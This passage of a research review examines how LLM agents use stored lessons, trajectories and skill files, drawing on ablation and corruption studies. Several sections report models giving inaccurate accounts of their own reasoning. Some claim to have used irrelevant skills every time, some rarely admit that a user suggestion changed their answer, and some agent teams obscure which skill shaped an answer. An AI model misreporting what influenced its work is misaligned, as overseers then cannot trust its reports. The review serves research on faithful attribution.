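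They distinguish two kinds of experience. A trajectory, which they call raw experience, is a step-by-step record of a successful attempt. A lesson, which they call condensed experience, is a short piece of advice a model has drawn from past successes and failures. Lessons are more like skill files than trajectories are, and a supervisor would read them for the same reason as skill files.

### Four systems that learn from past tasks

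The tests cover four systems, none of which retrains the model.

| System | What it stores | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Trajectories and lessons, all collected before the test | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters | Factual questions, simulated household chores, online shopping |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Past problems with their answers, and lessons it revises after each task | GPT-4o | Math and science questions |
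| ReasoningBank | Lessons only, with new ones added after each task | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites |
| G-Memory | Trajectories and lessons shared by several cooperating agents | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B | Household chores, fact checking |

All 13 models are older or smaller than the leading ones of December 2026.

The next table shows how Zhao and colleagues altered the stored text, using their example from ExpeL. The agent must find out why the wife of a Russian grand duke died. Its context contains a trajectory about which of two men died first and lessons such as looking up the exact name when search results conflict.

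| Change | Applied to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both | The heading stays, with nothing under it |
| Shuffle | Trajectories | The final answer comes before the searches that led to it |
| Irrelevant | Trajectories | A question about a man's birthplace, two searches for mathematicians, and the answer "yes" |
| Irrelevant | Lessons | "Literature contains various genres and styles." |
| Corrupt | Lessons | Tags reading CORRUPTED or ERROR_INFO interrupt the advice and replace a few words |
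| Filler | Lessons | Symbols such as `$$$ ###` |

They also ran each system with the trajectories or the lessons removed entirely, heading included.

### Damaged trajectories and damaged lessons

Damaging the trajectories usually lowered success, but damaging the lessons made little difference. The clearest figures come from G-Memory on ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks simulated in text. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

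| Model | Change | Success before | Success after | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Curated trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 78.4% | 47.8% | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | Trajectories from the agents' own runs emptied | 78.4% | 71.6% | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with symbols | 78.4% | 77.6% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Trajectories from the agents' own runs shuffled | 75.4% | 47.0% | 38 |

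A net loss of around 40 tasks is far more than chance would produce. The loss of nine is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

The same uncertainty applies to the small effects of damaged lessons. An ExpeL agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 53% of 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, with the original lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. With only 100 questions, a single comparison could easily miss a five-point benefit. But the effects were similarly small across systems and model sizes, so the wording of these lessons probably had no large effect on success.

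### When lessons are all the agent has

An agent might ignore lessons because the trajectories next to them are more useful. ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so it can be used to check this. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on all four groups of WebArena tasks. When they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant sentences or symbols, success fell only slightly or rose. Altered lessons also had small or inconsistent effects on Gemini 3 Pro and the two Qwen3 models. In Cho and Park's tests of skill search, DeepSeek-V3.2 did no worse with corrupted skills than with normal ones.

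Together, these two results suggest that the lessons helped for some reason other than their meaning. Removing them lowered success, but replacing them with symbols made little difference, so most of the gain remained without the advice. The symbols had the same heading and the same place in the prompt as the real lessons, and the heading might account for some of the gain. In ExpeL, for instance, it describes the lessons as experience from a similar task, to be used as references, which could prompt the agent to work more carefully.

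This reasoning holds only if the lessons really raised success and the symbols did about as well as the lessons. Neither is certain, because each condition was run only once.

### How strong the alterations were

In the published example, the corrupted lessons were still readable enough for the agent to tell that it should look up an exact name when search results conflict. So if the agent performs normally with such a lesson, that is only weak evidence that it ignored the lesson. Replacing the lesson with irrelevant sentences or symbols is a better test because it removes the advice completely.

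None of the published lesson examples gives the agent a wrong rule to follow. One reads "Literature contains various genres and styles," which an agent cannot act on. An agent that copied the irrelevant trajectory, however, would search for the wrong people and answer "yes" to a question about a place. Trajectories also show the format of the commands, as the worked examples did in Min and colleagues' experiments. Damaged trajectories may therefore have had a larger effect partly because of how they were damaged.

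A clearer test would be to change an arbitrary detail in a lesson, such as the change from `~KM` to `#KM` in the publishing skill. Replacing a skill's procedure with a misleading one while keeping its name works the same way.

*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) shows that plausible errors can harm an agent's memory much more than random text does. The agent kept a text memory of past conversations, and the researchers corrupted some of the material it used to rewrite that memory. At the 40% corruption level, plausible wrong details lowered recall by 17 points, while random text did little harm. On questions whose answer appeared several times, with at least one copy intact, the agent scored 79% when the damaged copies were random text but only 40% when they contained wrong details. It had also labeled much of the random text as corrupted without being told to. The task was to recall facts, so the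 figures may not carry over to advice, but an agent may likewise recognize symbols as useless and still believe a false lesson.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues offer three reasons why agents make so little use of lessons. The first is that many lessons are vague or do not fit the task. To support this, they examined WebArena tasks that an agent passed without lessons and failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types:

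- The lesson drew the agent away from what the user had asked for.
- The agent relied on an assumption about the website that did not match the current page.
- The agent jumped to a conclusion without checking it.

Distraction from the user's goal accounted for 61–87% of these failures with the two Qwen3 models, depending on the website, and 19–45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, a search for Anker chargers showed no Anker products. The agent cited a lesson about incomplete search results and told the user it had found none. Without the lessons, it pressed Enter after typing the search and found several. These failures show how a lesson can do harm, but they are odd evidence that agents disregard lessons, since in each type of failure the agent seems to have taken the lesson too seriously.

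The second proposed cause is that the model attends mostly to the current trajectory, meaning the record of what it has done so far on the task. To measure this, they used a gradient, which shows how much the model's output would change if one part of its input or calculation changed very slightly. Their score for the link between two tokens is

A × |∂L/∂A|,

where A is the attention the model pays to the earlier token and L is the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds its own output. They average the scores over each part of the prompt. Lessons scored low in every layer of the Qwen3 models, stored trajectories scored moderately, and the current trajectory dominated the later layers.

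This is weak evidence that lessons had no influence, for several reasons:

- The scores cover only the prompt before the agent's last action. A lesson may have led the agent to look in the right cupboard ten steps earlier, and by the end that influence is part of the current trajectory.
- Averaging over tokens can hide one decisive word in a long lesson.
- To save memory, they replaced the score with a simpler one based on the gradients of the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. Earlier work found that the two are correlated, but they are not the same measure.
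- When they emptied the lessons, the score for that part of the prompt rose in the early and middle layers, although it no longer contained any advice.

The third proposed cause is that the model can already do some tasks without help. This was tested by running ExpeL on two more sets of questions that require several facts, with 100 questions from each. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

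| Stored experience | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Trajectories altered | 63–65 | 43–47 | 55–60 | 41–42 |
| Lessons altered | 63–65 | 44–47 | 56–60 | 34–44 |

Here even damaged trajectories made little difference. But the models got 38% to 63% of the questions wrong with unaltered experience, so their scores had room to rise. Prior knowledge may explain the questions they got right. For the rest, a likelier explanation is that advice on how to search did not supply the missing facts.

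The same group's later paper, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fits the third cause better. The researchers let agents decide when to request stored experience. With ReasoningBank on household chores, Qwen3-32B made 2.17 requests per task on average, while GPT-5.2 made almost none. The researchers also tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests that returned nothing. Success fell in all six ReasoningBank comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. They did not test replacing the lessons with symbols, so the drop could come from losing the advice or just from losing the text.

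Agents depend much more on stored text when it is their only record of the current task. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained agents to save notes before the harness cleared their context. It then split each run just after the first clearing and continued it with intact notes, blank notes, or notes of the same length from another task. Blank notes lowered average success by 14.1 points, and another task's notes lowered it by 11.5. Since the other task's notes were the same length as the originals, the agents needed the content. Unlike a general lesson, these notes held details that the agent could not guess and would have had to find again.

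### The same success rate with different actions

Zhao and colleagues mostly compare success rates, which can miss changes in what an agent does. Their logs contain likely examples. In one WebArena task, a user asks what refund to expect for an order canceled in 2022. With lessons in its context, the agent cited "Memory Item 3", a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, and answered from the list. Without lessons, it opened the order page.

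The paper presents the run with the lesson as a failure, but the grade looks wrong. The run without lessons passed with a refund of $365.42, and another example in the paper dates that order to May 2023. The run with the lesson reported an order from October 2022. Whichever answer was right, the agent referred to a specific piece of advice and acted on it. With only one pair of runs, though, we can't rule out that it would have skipped the order page without the lesson.

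The failure counts also suggest that many outcomes changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping site, the published percentages are possible only if at least 31 of the 187 tasks were harmful flips. Lessons raised overall success there, so if these are the same runs, helpful flips must have outnumbered harmful ones. At least 63 tasks, about a third, would then have had different outcomes with and without lessons. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs. The averages don't show whether the agent passed the same tasks with the real lessons as with the symbols, but a task-by-task comparison would.

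*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) shows the effect on actions more directly. An agent had 24 turns to complete ten linked tasks in a simulated project. After ten turns, the harness shortened the agent's context and added a digest of project facts. In one condition, Liu kept the digest's format and position but replaced the facts that the agent could look up again with invented facts about nonexistent tasks and resources.

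When the digest contained invented facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average number of lookups rose from 20.4 to 31.9, with an increase in all 20 pairs of runs. The share of tasks completed went from 75% to 81%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5.5 also made more lookups with the invented facts, with no clear change in completion. With a shorter digest, the invented facts had no clear effect on either model's lookups. The experiment shows that success rates can miss effects of the digest's content on an agent's behavior. It doesn't show how agents treat lessons from earlier tasks, because the digest's facts were about the current task.

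A change in an agent's actions can matter even when its success rate stays the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from harmless tasks could make agents less safe in high-risk situations, a change that success rates on ordinary tasks would not reveal.

### Records that changed whom agents consulted

In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain in Answer Accuracy*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) measured actions and results separately. Six agents answered HotpotQA questions together, and each saw one passage. Two always received passages with evidence, while the other four received irrelevant ones, and none knew which was which. In each of three rounds, every agent read one agent's previous answer and then revised its own.

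A selection algorithm chose whose answer each agent would read and kept numerical records of how useful each choice had been, judged against the correct answers. After 40 questions, Chu and colleagues started a second set of 40 with either the saved records or empty ones. They repeated this 12 times for each of two models, with different assignments of passages. The table shows the effect of the saved records, with 95% confidence intervals. Answer accuracy is an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

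| Model | Choices of another agent with evidence | Final answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.88 points (0.77 to 9.00) | −1.26 points (−3.15 to +0.62) |
| Gemma-4-31B | +4.09 points (1.80 to 6.37) | +0.23 points (−0.57 to +1.04) |

The records changed whom the agents consulted but did not clearly improve accuracy. One reason may be that only about one choice in 20 moved to an agent with evidence. Another is that agents often kept their own answers. When a Qwen agent read a different answer from its own, it adopted it only about a quarter of the time.

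The study shows that stored experience can change an agent's behavior without a detectable change in the final score. It does not test whether a model understands stored advice, because the language models never read these records. Saved records can also go out of date. In a further test with Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues gave the evidence to two different agents after the first 40 questions. Accuracy was then 1.50 points lower with the saved records than with empty ones (−2.79 to −0.20), though this comparison was exploratory.

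### Skills distilled from the same traces

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable view of condensed experience. They collected successful and failed runs of command-line and other computer tasks and stored them in two forms. For workflow memory, they cleaned up the runs and appended them to the task instruction. For a skill file, a model wrote a general procedure from the same runs, and the agent had to open the file to read it. They tested GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

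In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill, 55.9% with workflow memory and 59.1% with neither. The skill led workflow memory by 6.06 points (95% interval 0.76 to 11.36) and no stored experience by 2.84 points (95% interval −2.27 to 7.95). Much of the 6.06-point lead therefore comes from the poor results with workflow memory, which often led agents to run out of time. Agents also received the skill and workflow memory in different ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distilling the runs.

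A language model then compared the logs and classified how each skill had affected the run. It labeled 65.7% of cases as procedural anchoring, where the skill gave the agent a usable sequence of steps or checks, and only 4.5% as supplying missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues conclude that skills work mainly by stabilizing agents' behavior.

These labels do not measure dependence. The judge classed only 0.2% of runs with a skill as successes the agent achieved on its own, although agents succeeded in 59.1% of runs without one. It also labeled 10.4% of the runs without stored experience as "skill-guided success", even though those runs had no skill. A human checked the categories against a sample of logs, but did not check the judgments for all 528 comparisons.

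Jiang and colleagues found better evidence that content matters when they varied how many of the five source runs had succeeded and kept the skill format and tasks the same. The table compares the two extremes.

| Model | Tasks | No stored experience | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
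| GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

Skills from successful runs did 21 to 33 points better than skills from failed ones. The presence of a skill file cannot explain the gap, because the agent had one in both cases. Generic advice was not enough either. On the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks with Gemini, a short plan based only on the task instruction led to 47.7% success, and a template that stressed testing led to 59.2%.

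The source runs came from the same tasks that the agents later attempted, so a skill based on five successful runs could contain much of a working solution. The model that wrote the skills had instructions to leave out file paths and task data, but the skills could still include the method. An ordinary skill store rarely contains a procedure based on repeated successes at the exact task the agent is about to do.

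### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | What the system stored | What used it | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | General lessons and past trajectories | The language model | Success with intact, damaged and missing text |
| Chu and colleagues | Numerical records about other agents | A selection algorithm | Choices and accuracy with saved, shuffled and empty records |
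| Jiang and colleagues | Procedures written from runs of the same task | The language model, if it opened the file | Success with skills, workflow memory and neither |

The results of the peer-memory study and *Demystifying Agent Skills* are consistent. The 6.06-point gain in *Demystifying Agent Skills* is relative to workflow memory, which has no equivalent in the peer-memory study. Both studies compare stored experience with none, and neither found a clear overall gain. The average in *Demystifying Agent Skills* understates what a good skill can do because it includes skills written entirely from failed runs, which lowered success.

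The results of Jiang and colleagues and those of Zhao and colleagues seem harder to reconcile. Jiang's agents did better with distilled procedures than with records of past runs, while Zhao's agents depended more on the records. But an agent can depend heavily on a text that helps it little. It might copy a long record closely, including the detours, and run out of time. The lessons also differed in how much new information they gave the agent. A capable model may check an exact name without being advised to, while a procedure from successful runs of the same task can contain steps it would otherwise miss.

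The two studies conflict if Zhao and colleagues' result means that agents generally ignore the meaning of condensed text. The gap between skills written from successful runs and those written from failed runs is strong evidence against that interpretation. A direct test would replace the steps in skills from successful runs with symbols or with plausible but wrong steps, then record the agent's actions and whether it succeeds.

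## Swapping names and procedures, and asking agents what they used

In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (July 2026), Hu, Qi and colleagues replaced a skill's steps in this way, using logic puzzles and math problems instead of computer tasks. They also put the original steps under another skill's name. After each answer, they asked the model which skills it had used, so the study compares the model's dependence on a skill with its reported use of that skill on the same runs.

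### The problems and the seven versions

The 300 logic puzzles use invented words, so a model can't recall the answers from its training. In one puzzle, a chain of categories (numpus, lorpusoid and shumpusling) leads to the conclusion that a character called Alex is loud. The model must judge whether a statement is true or false, so guessing gets about half the answers right. Each puzzle also contains false trails to the wrong answer, and a model follows one if it applies a particular rule backwards. The 283 math problems come from MATH-500, a public set of competition problems.

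The table shows the versions for the logic puzzles. The math versions follow the same pattern.

| Version | Name shown | Procedure supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | None | None |
| Correct | Forward Chaining | Apply the rules in one direction, starting from the facts |
| Paraphrase | Forward Chaining | The same procedure in other words |
| Misleading | Forward Chaining | The same procedure with a false rule that permits backward steps |
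| Name swap | Contradiction Checking | The forward-chaining procedure |
| Content swap | Forward Chaining | Try to prove the opposite of a candidate answer, and revise the answer if that works |
| Irrelevant | Problem Formalization | A complete procedure that does not apply to the puzzle |

Twelve models attempted the logic puzzles: Qwen2.5-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, each in sizes of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the nano and mini versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Six of them also attempted the math problems. All are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

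The skill's text was already in the prompt, so the model did not have to open a file. After the software recorded the answer, Hu and colleagues used a separate message to ask the model to classify the supplied skill as "used" or "unused" without changing the answer. This order kept the question from influencing the answer. Models still claimed to have used the correct skill 98% to 100% of the time when asked for the answer and the claim together, so the order made little difference to the claims.

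### Measuring dependence and claimed use

Hu and colleagues count a run as showing dependence if its final answer differs from the same model's answer without the skill. Claimed use means the model lists the skill as used. They call dependence without claimed use "silent uptake" and claimed use without dependence "performative use."

Suppose an agent attempts 100 problems with these results:

| | Skill claimed | Skill not claimed |
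|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 10 |
| Answer unchanged | 50 | 10 |

The claims disagree with the measured dependence in 10 + 50 cases, or 60%. The silent uptake rate is the share of changed answers for which the agent claimed nothing, which is 10/40, or 25%. The performative use rate is the share of claims with no change in the answer, which is 50/80, or 62.5%. The attribution fidelity score combines the two kinds of error:

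score = 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 10 + 50) = 0.5.

A score of 1 means that the agent said it used the skill in exactly the cases where its answer changed. If the agent had said so in 80 cases chosen at random, it would have scored about 0.53, so a score of 0.5 is roughly what guessing would produce.

The score also rises when a skill changes more answers, even if the agent's claims carry no information. For an agent that always claims to have used the skill, the score is 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share of answers that changed. With the correct logic skill, GPT-5.4-mini tied for the highest score, 0.72, because it claimed to use the skill every time and 56% of its answers changed. The separate rates of dependence and claimed use are therefore more useful than the combined score.

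### Same procedure, different name

The next table shows results on the logic puzzles for two models. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points relative to no skill.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: accuracy | Answers changed | Skill claimed | Qwen2.5-14B: accuracy | Answers changed | Skill claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +52 | 56% | 100% | +17 | 29% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | +56 | 58% | 100% | +14 | 32% | 100% |
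| Misleading | +50 | 54% | 100% | +15 | 30% | 100% |
| Name swap | +50 | 53% | 100% | +16 | 31% | 71% |
| Content swap | −1 | 14% | 100% | +1 | 26% | 97% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 10% | 100% | +1 | 31% | 0% |

The correct procedure raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 52 points under its own name and by 50 under another skill's name. A different procedure under the correct name lowered accuracy by 1 point. The name swap produced 155 helpful flips and 4 harmful ones, a split that chance could not plausibly produce, while the content swap produced 19 and 22. The contrast between the two swaps is strong evidence that the model depended on the steps themselves.

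The content swap is also a demanding control, because its replacement text is much closer to the real procedure than unrelated advice would be. Checking for contradictions is a sensible way to approach these puzzles, yet it gave GPT-5.4-mini no benefit, so general encouragement to reason carefully can't explain the gain.

GPT-5.4-mini claimed to have used the skill in every run with every version, including the irrelevant one. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy depended on the procedure, but its claims depended partly on the name. It claimed to have used the useful procedure less often when it had the wrong name (71%) than the useless procedure when it had the right name (97%).

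GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy without a skill was only 29%, well below guessing, although the older GPT-5-mini solved every puzzle. Formatting was not the cause, since the software could read all of GPT-5.4-mini's answers. The false trails may have misled the model, or it may have done little reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* lists "none" as the default reasoning effort, and Hu and colleagues do not state which setting they used. With more reasoning, the model might have found the method by itself and gained much less from the skill.

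### Models that barely changed, and one that the skill misled

For nine of the twelve models, the correct skill changed accuracy on the logic puzzles by at most 5 points. GPT-4.1-mini already solved 94% of them without the skill and GPT-5-mini solved 100%, so they had little or no room to improve. The 7-billion-parameter models stayed close to the level of guessing, apparently because they couldn't carry out the procedure well enough to benefit.

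On the math problems, no version changed any model's accuracy by more than 5 points. The models already solved 77% to 87% without a skill. Some may also have memorized part of the set, and a procedure adds little when a model remembers the problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 21% of them, compared with 4% for Llama3.1-8B. Three of the six models in the math test are larger relatives of that Qwen model.

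The misleading procedure lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 100% to 81%. None of the other five versions changed more than about 1% of GPT-5-mini's answers, so the false rule almost certainly caused the drop. The other eleven models did about as well with the misleading procedure as with the correct one. The false rule allowed backward steps but did not require them, so a model could follow the rest of the text without taking one. The one model harmed had not needed a skill, and someone reading the file could not have predicted which models would act on the false rule.

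### Trying to detect dependence from a single run

Hu and colleagues also checked whether an observer could detect dependence without a second run. They compared four signs of skill use across 3,600 logic runs, 34% of which showed dependence:

- The model claimed to have used the skill.
- Its written reasoning contained the phrase "forward chain".
- Its reasoning resembled the skill's text, according to a numerical measure of similarity.
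- A language model read the skill and the reasoning and judged that the procedure had affected the answer.

| Sign | Runs flagged | Flagged runs that showed dependence (precision) | Dependent runs flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed use | 95% | 32% | 90% |
| Mention of the skill | 7% | 37% | 8% |
| Similar text | 49% | 31% | 45% |
| Language model's judgment | 76% | 31% | 69% |

Flagging runs at random would give a precision of about 34%, so none of the four signs was much better than chance. The models' claims to have used the skill caught 90% of the dependent runs only because the models made that claim almost every time.

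Some answers probably changed by chance, and no one could tell which ones from a single log, so the low precision is partly a result of how the study measures dependence. But the agents' claims are unreliable even without this problem. GPT-5.4-mini's answers changed in 56% of runs with the correct procedure and 10% with the irrelevant one, yet it claimed to have used both every time.

### How many of the changes are due to chance

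The study has no rerun baseline. According to its appendices, each rate comes from one run per version, and the confidence intervals cover the choice of problems but not variation between runs. All six skill versions are compared with the same no-skill run, so an unusual answer in that run can count as dependence six times.

The local models always chose the most likely next token, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that rounding differences between hardware setups changed the answers of two of these models even with this setting. The answers of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini could also vary because Hu and colleagues could not set the temperature to zero. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, those models reject requests that set a temperature.

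An uncertain model might change its answer whenever the prompt changed, even if every run were repeatable. The irrelevant skill changed 44% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on the logic puzzles, while the correct skill changed 29%. This model was right about half the time, and two sets of random guesses would disagree on half the puzzles. With the content swap, it had 42 helpful flips and 46 harmful ones. Hu and colleagues take such opposing flips as evidence that a skill can change many decisions without changing average accuracy, but for this model, almost any added text might have done the same.

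They also note that dependence varied with proof length while claims stayed constant. With the misleading skill, the typical gap between the proof lengths with the most and the least dependence was 17 points. But each length had only 60 puzzles, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 14 points if the true rate were 30% at every length.

The correct version and the paraphrase have the same meaning, so the share of puzzles on which their answers differ would measure how often a harmless rewording changes an answer. Hu and colleagues have the paired answers needed to calculate this share, but they report only how each version compares with no skill.

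The contrast between the two swaps for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5-mini's loss with the false rule are both too large for these problems to explain. A test on 200 easier puzzles without false trails avoids these problems. Eight models solved every puzzle both with and without the correct skill, so the skill changed none of their answers, but all eight claimed to have used it in at least some runs.

### The same answer by a different route

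Those claims may have been true. A model that solves an easy puzzle by applying the rules forward has done what the skill describes. The question did not define "used" as "would have answered differently without it", so the model may have meant that it followed the procedure. Most models rarely or only sometimes claimed to have used the irrelevant skill, which suggests that their claims partly reflected whether a skill suited the puzzle.

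The skill may also have changed how a model reached the same answer. Zhou and colleagues recorded many differences between the logs of coding agents with and without skills, although the average pass rate barely changed. A true-or-false answer shows even less of how a model worked than a pass rate does. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a skill can affect the reasoning without changing the answer, yet their definition of performative use includes such cases.

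The same problem would arise with the publishing skill. Suppose an agent publishes a correct release with or without the file, but runs the tests before changing the version number only when it has the file. Someone who compared only the finished releases would class the agent's claim to have used the skill as performative, although the log would show that the claim was at least partly right.

### Claims by newer models

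Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave newer models short factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to name any information their answer depended on. They also ran each question four times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when shown it, but in at most one of the four runs without it. It counted as non-influential if the model gave a different answer despite the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it. The researchers left out the cases in between.

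| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

The most common error was failing to admit that a suggestion had changed the answer, and most of the eleven leading models tested seldom admitted it. The models in the skill study made the opposite error, claiming to have used a relevant skill almost every time.

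The kind of text probably explains part of this difference. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B never credited an influential user suggestion. When the same suggested answers appeared as web search output, it credited 94% of the influential ones and 49% of the non-influential ones. A skill is a named, official-looking procedure, so models may credit it as readily as a search result. Nobody has run this test on the newer models with skill files.

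Qwen3-8B still omitted 96% of the influential suggestions when given a more precise instruction to name information only if the answer would change without it. After the researchers trained the model on its own answers, with each closing statement corrected to match the measured influence, it omitted only 14% and wrongly credited 14% of the non-influential suggestions. Training can therefore make a model's claims informative, at least for short answers and for the kinds of text included in the training.

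The wording of the question can still matter. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asks models that read both text and images how a missing input would change their answers. Removing one cue from the question raised the predicted rate of changed answers on one dataset from 10% to 32%. With reworded questions, the actual rate was still higher than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons.

### Skills in teams of agents

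Hu and colleagues also tested teams of agents on half of the problems. In a logic team, one agent handled the facts, another handled the rules, a third checked the work, and a fourth combined their messages into an answer. Only one specialist received the skill, and the researchers checked whether removing it changed the team's answer.

On the logic puzzles, removing the skill changed the team's answer in 1% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. Afterwards, the teams seldom named both the skill and the agent that had it. With Qwen2.5-14B, 33% of the answers changed, and the team failed to identify the source in all of those cases. Hu and colleagues call this skill laundering. One example counts as laundering even though the team credited the right agent, the rule specialist, because it named the skills as "logical reasoning" and "derivation" instead of Forward Chaining.

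Correctly naming the source also didn't show that the source had influenced the answer. The team of GPT-5-mini agents named the right skill and agent in 71% of cases, but removing the skill changed only 1% of its answers.

Working in a team could also weaken a skill's effect. GPT-5.4-nano changed 56% of its answers when it worked alone with the correct skill, but the team changed only 11%. On the puzzles both attempted, the estimated drop was 47 points (95% interval 37 to 55). The other agents may have corrected or ignored the skill holder's contributions. The six models tested on math showed no clear difference between working alone and in a team.

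Teams without a skill also named a skill or a source. They did so on at least 95% of the logic puzzles with eleven of the twelve models, and on 59% with the twelfth, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On the math problems, the rate was at least 99% for five of the six models and 77% for the other.

These rates partly reflect the form the teams filled in. It asked for the most influential agent, the skills used and the agent that supplied each skill. Naming any skill or source counted as an error, but an agent might reasonably list "logical reasoning" as a skill in the everyday sense. A fairer form would state that "skill" means a supplied file and offer "no file" as an answer. Still, a supervisor relying on this form could not have told which teams had received a skill.

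Judging a skill by whether it appears in successful runs has a similar weakness. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) altered one agent's skill to include an instruction to reply "not mentioned" unless the source text contained the answer word for word. One method credited each run separately, and its estimate of the skill's value rose from 0.04 to 0.12 over three rounds. The skill was present in every run, so this method also credited it for the successes. A second method compared runs of the same question, rated the skill harmful and removed it in the third round.

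### From puzzles to agents that choose their skills

According to *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), Hu and colleagues tested single agents on single-turn question answering. The model reads the problem and the skill together and replies once. It can't run a test, notice an error or return to the file, so the effects may differ considerably in size for an agent that works on a code repository for an hour.

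The same paper describes ASSAY, a method closer to such work, which hides skills at random during software tasks and compares success with and without each one. In a test with GPT-5.1, 103 skills and 15 tasks, the effects of more than 90% of the skills varied by over 40 points between their best and worst tasks. Some of that spread must be noise, since the best and worst of many uncertain estimates will be far apart even if the true effects are equal. But if much of it is real, testing a skill on one kind of task reveals little about its effect on another.

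Names probably matter more in ordinary use than they did in the swap experiment, where the prompt included the procedure whatever its name. An agent in a normal harness chooses from names and descriptions before it sees any steps. If the publishing skill were renamed "Image compression", the agent might never open it, even if the new name would make no difference once the agent had read the steps. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) shows that other skills in the list can also affect this choice. Installing a similar skill lowered use of the original by about 20 points in Claude Code and 18 in Codex, on the same 193 pairs of skills.

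Names and descriptions can also omit what an agent needs to choose well. *SkillRouter* (2026) tested methods for finding the right skill in a collection of 80,000. The methods' accuracy fell by 37 to 44 points without access to the skills' bodies, according to *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026).

Lee and colleagues plan to test how agents choose which skills to open, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each in four harnesses. In one experiment, they will give a skill the name of one kind of task and the description of another, then record whether agents open the skill that matches the task by name, the one that matches by description, both or neither. Another experiment will measure whether having a skill available makes an agent run tests or update code comments without being asked. It will count these actions whether or not the agent opens the skill, so it could detect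 an effect of the name and description alone.

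## What a reader of a skill store can conclude

A skill file can help a reader predict what an agent will do without showing which text to change to make it act differently. Suppose a publishing skill includes a step to run the full test suite, and the agent runs the suite in 95% of releases with the skill and 94% without it. A reader who expects the agent to run the tests will almost always be right, but deleting the step would change almost nothing. An owner who wants shorter releases would have to add an instruction against running the full suite and check that the agent follows it.

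The `~KM` format may be just as predictable, but the agent can get it only from the skill, so the owner can change it by editing the rule.

Without any of the skills or rules written for Giampieri's repository, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 20.8% of the new tasks that tested the repository's house rules, while Claude Sonnet 5 passed 88.9%, including every task about handling money. Someone who read the money rule would have predicted Sonnet 5's code correctly, but the rule was not the reason Sonnet 5 wrote it that way.

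### Combining the text, the behavior and the ablation

The table shows what a reader can conclude from different combinations of text, behavior and test result, assuming enough runs to rule out chance. Some rows are based on invented lines added to the publishing skill.

| Text in the store | What the agent does | After removal of the text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Run the full test suite" | Runs it | Still runs it | The text predicts the action but does not cause it, so deleting it removes nothing |
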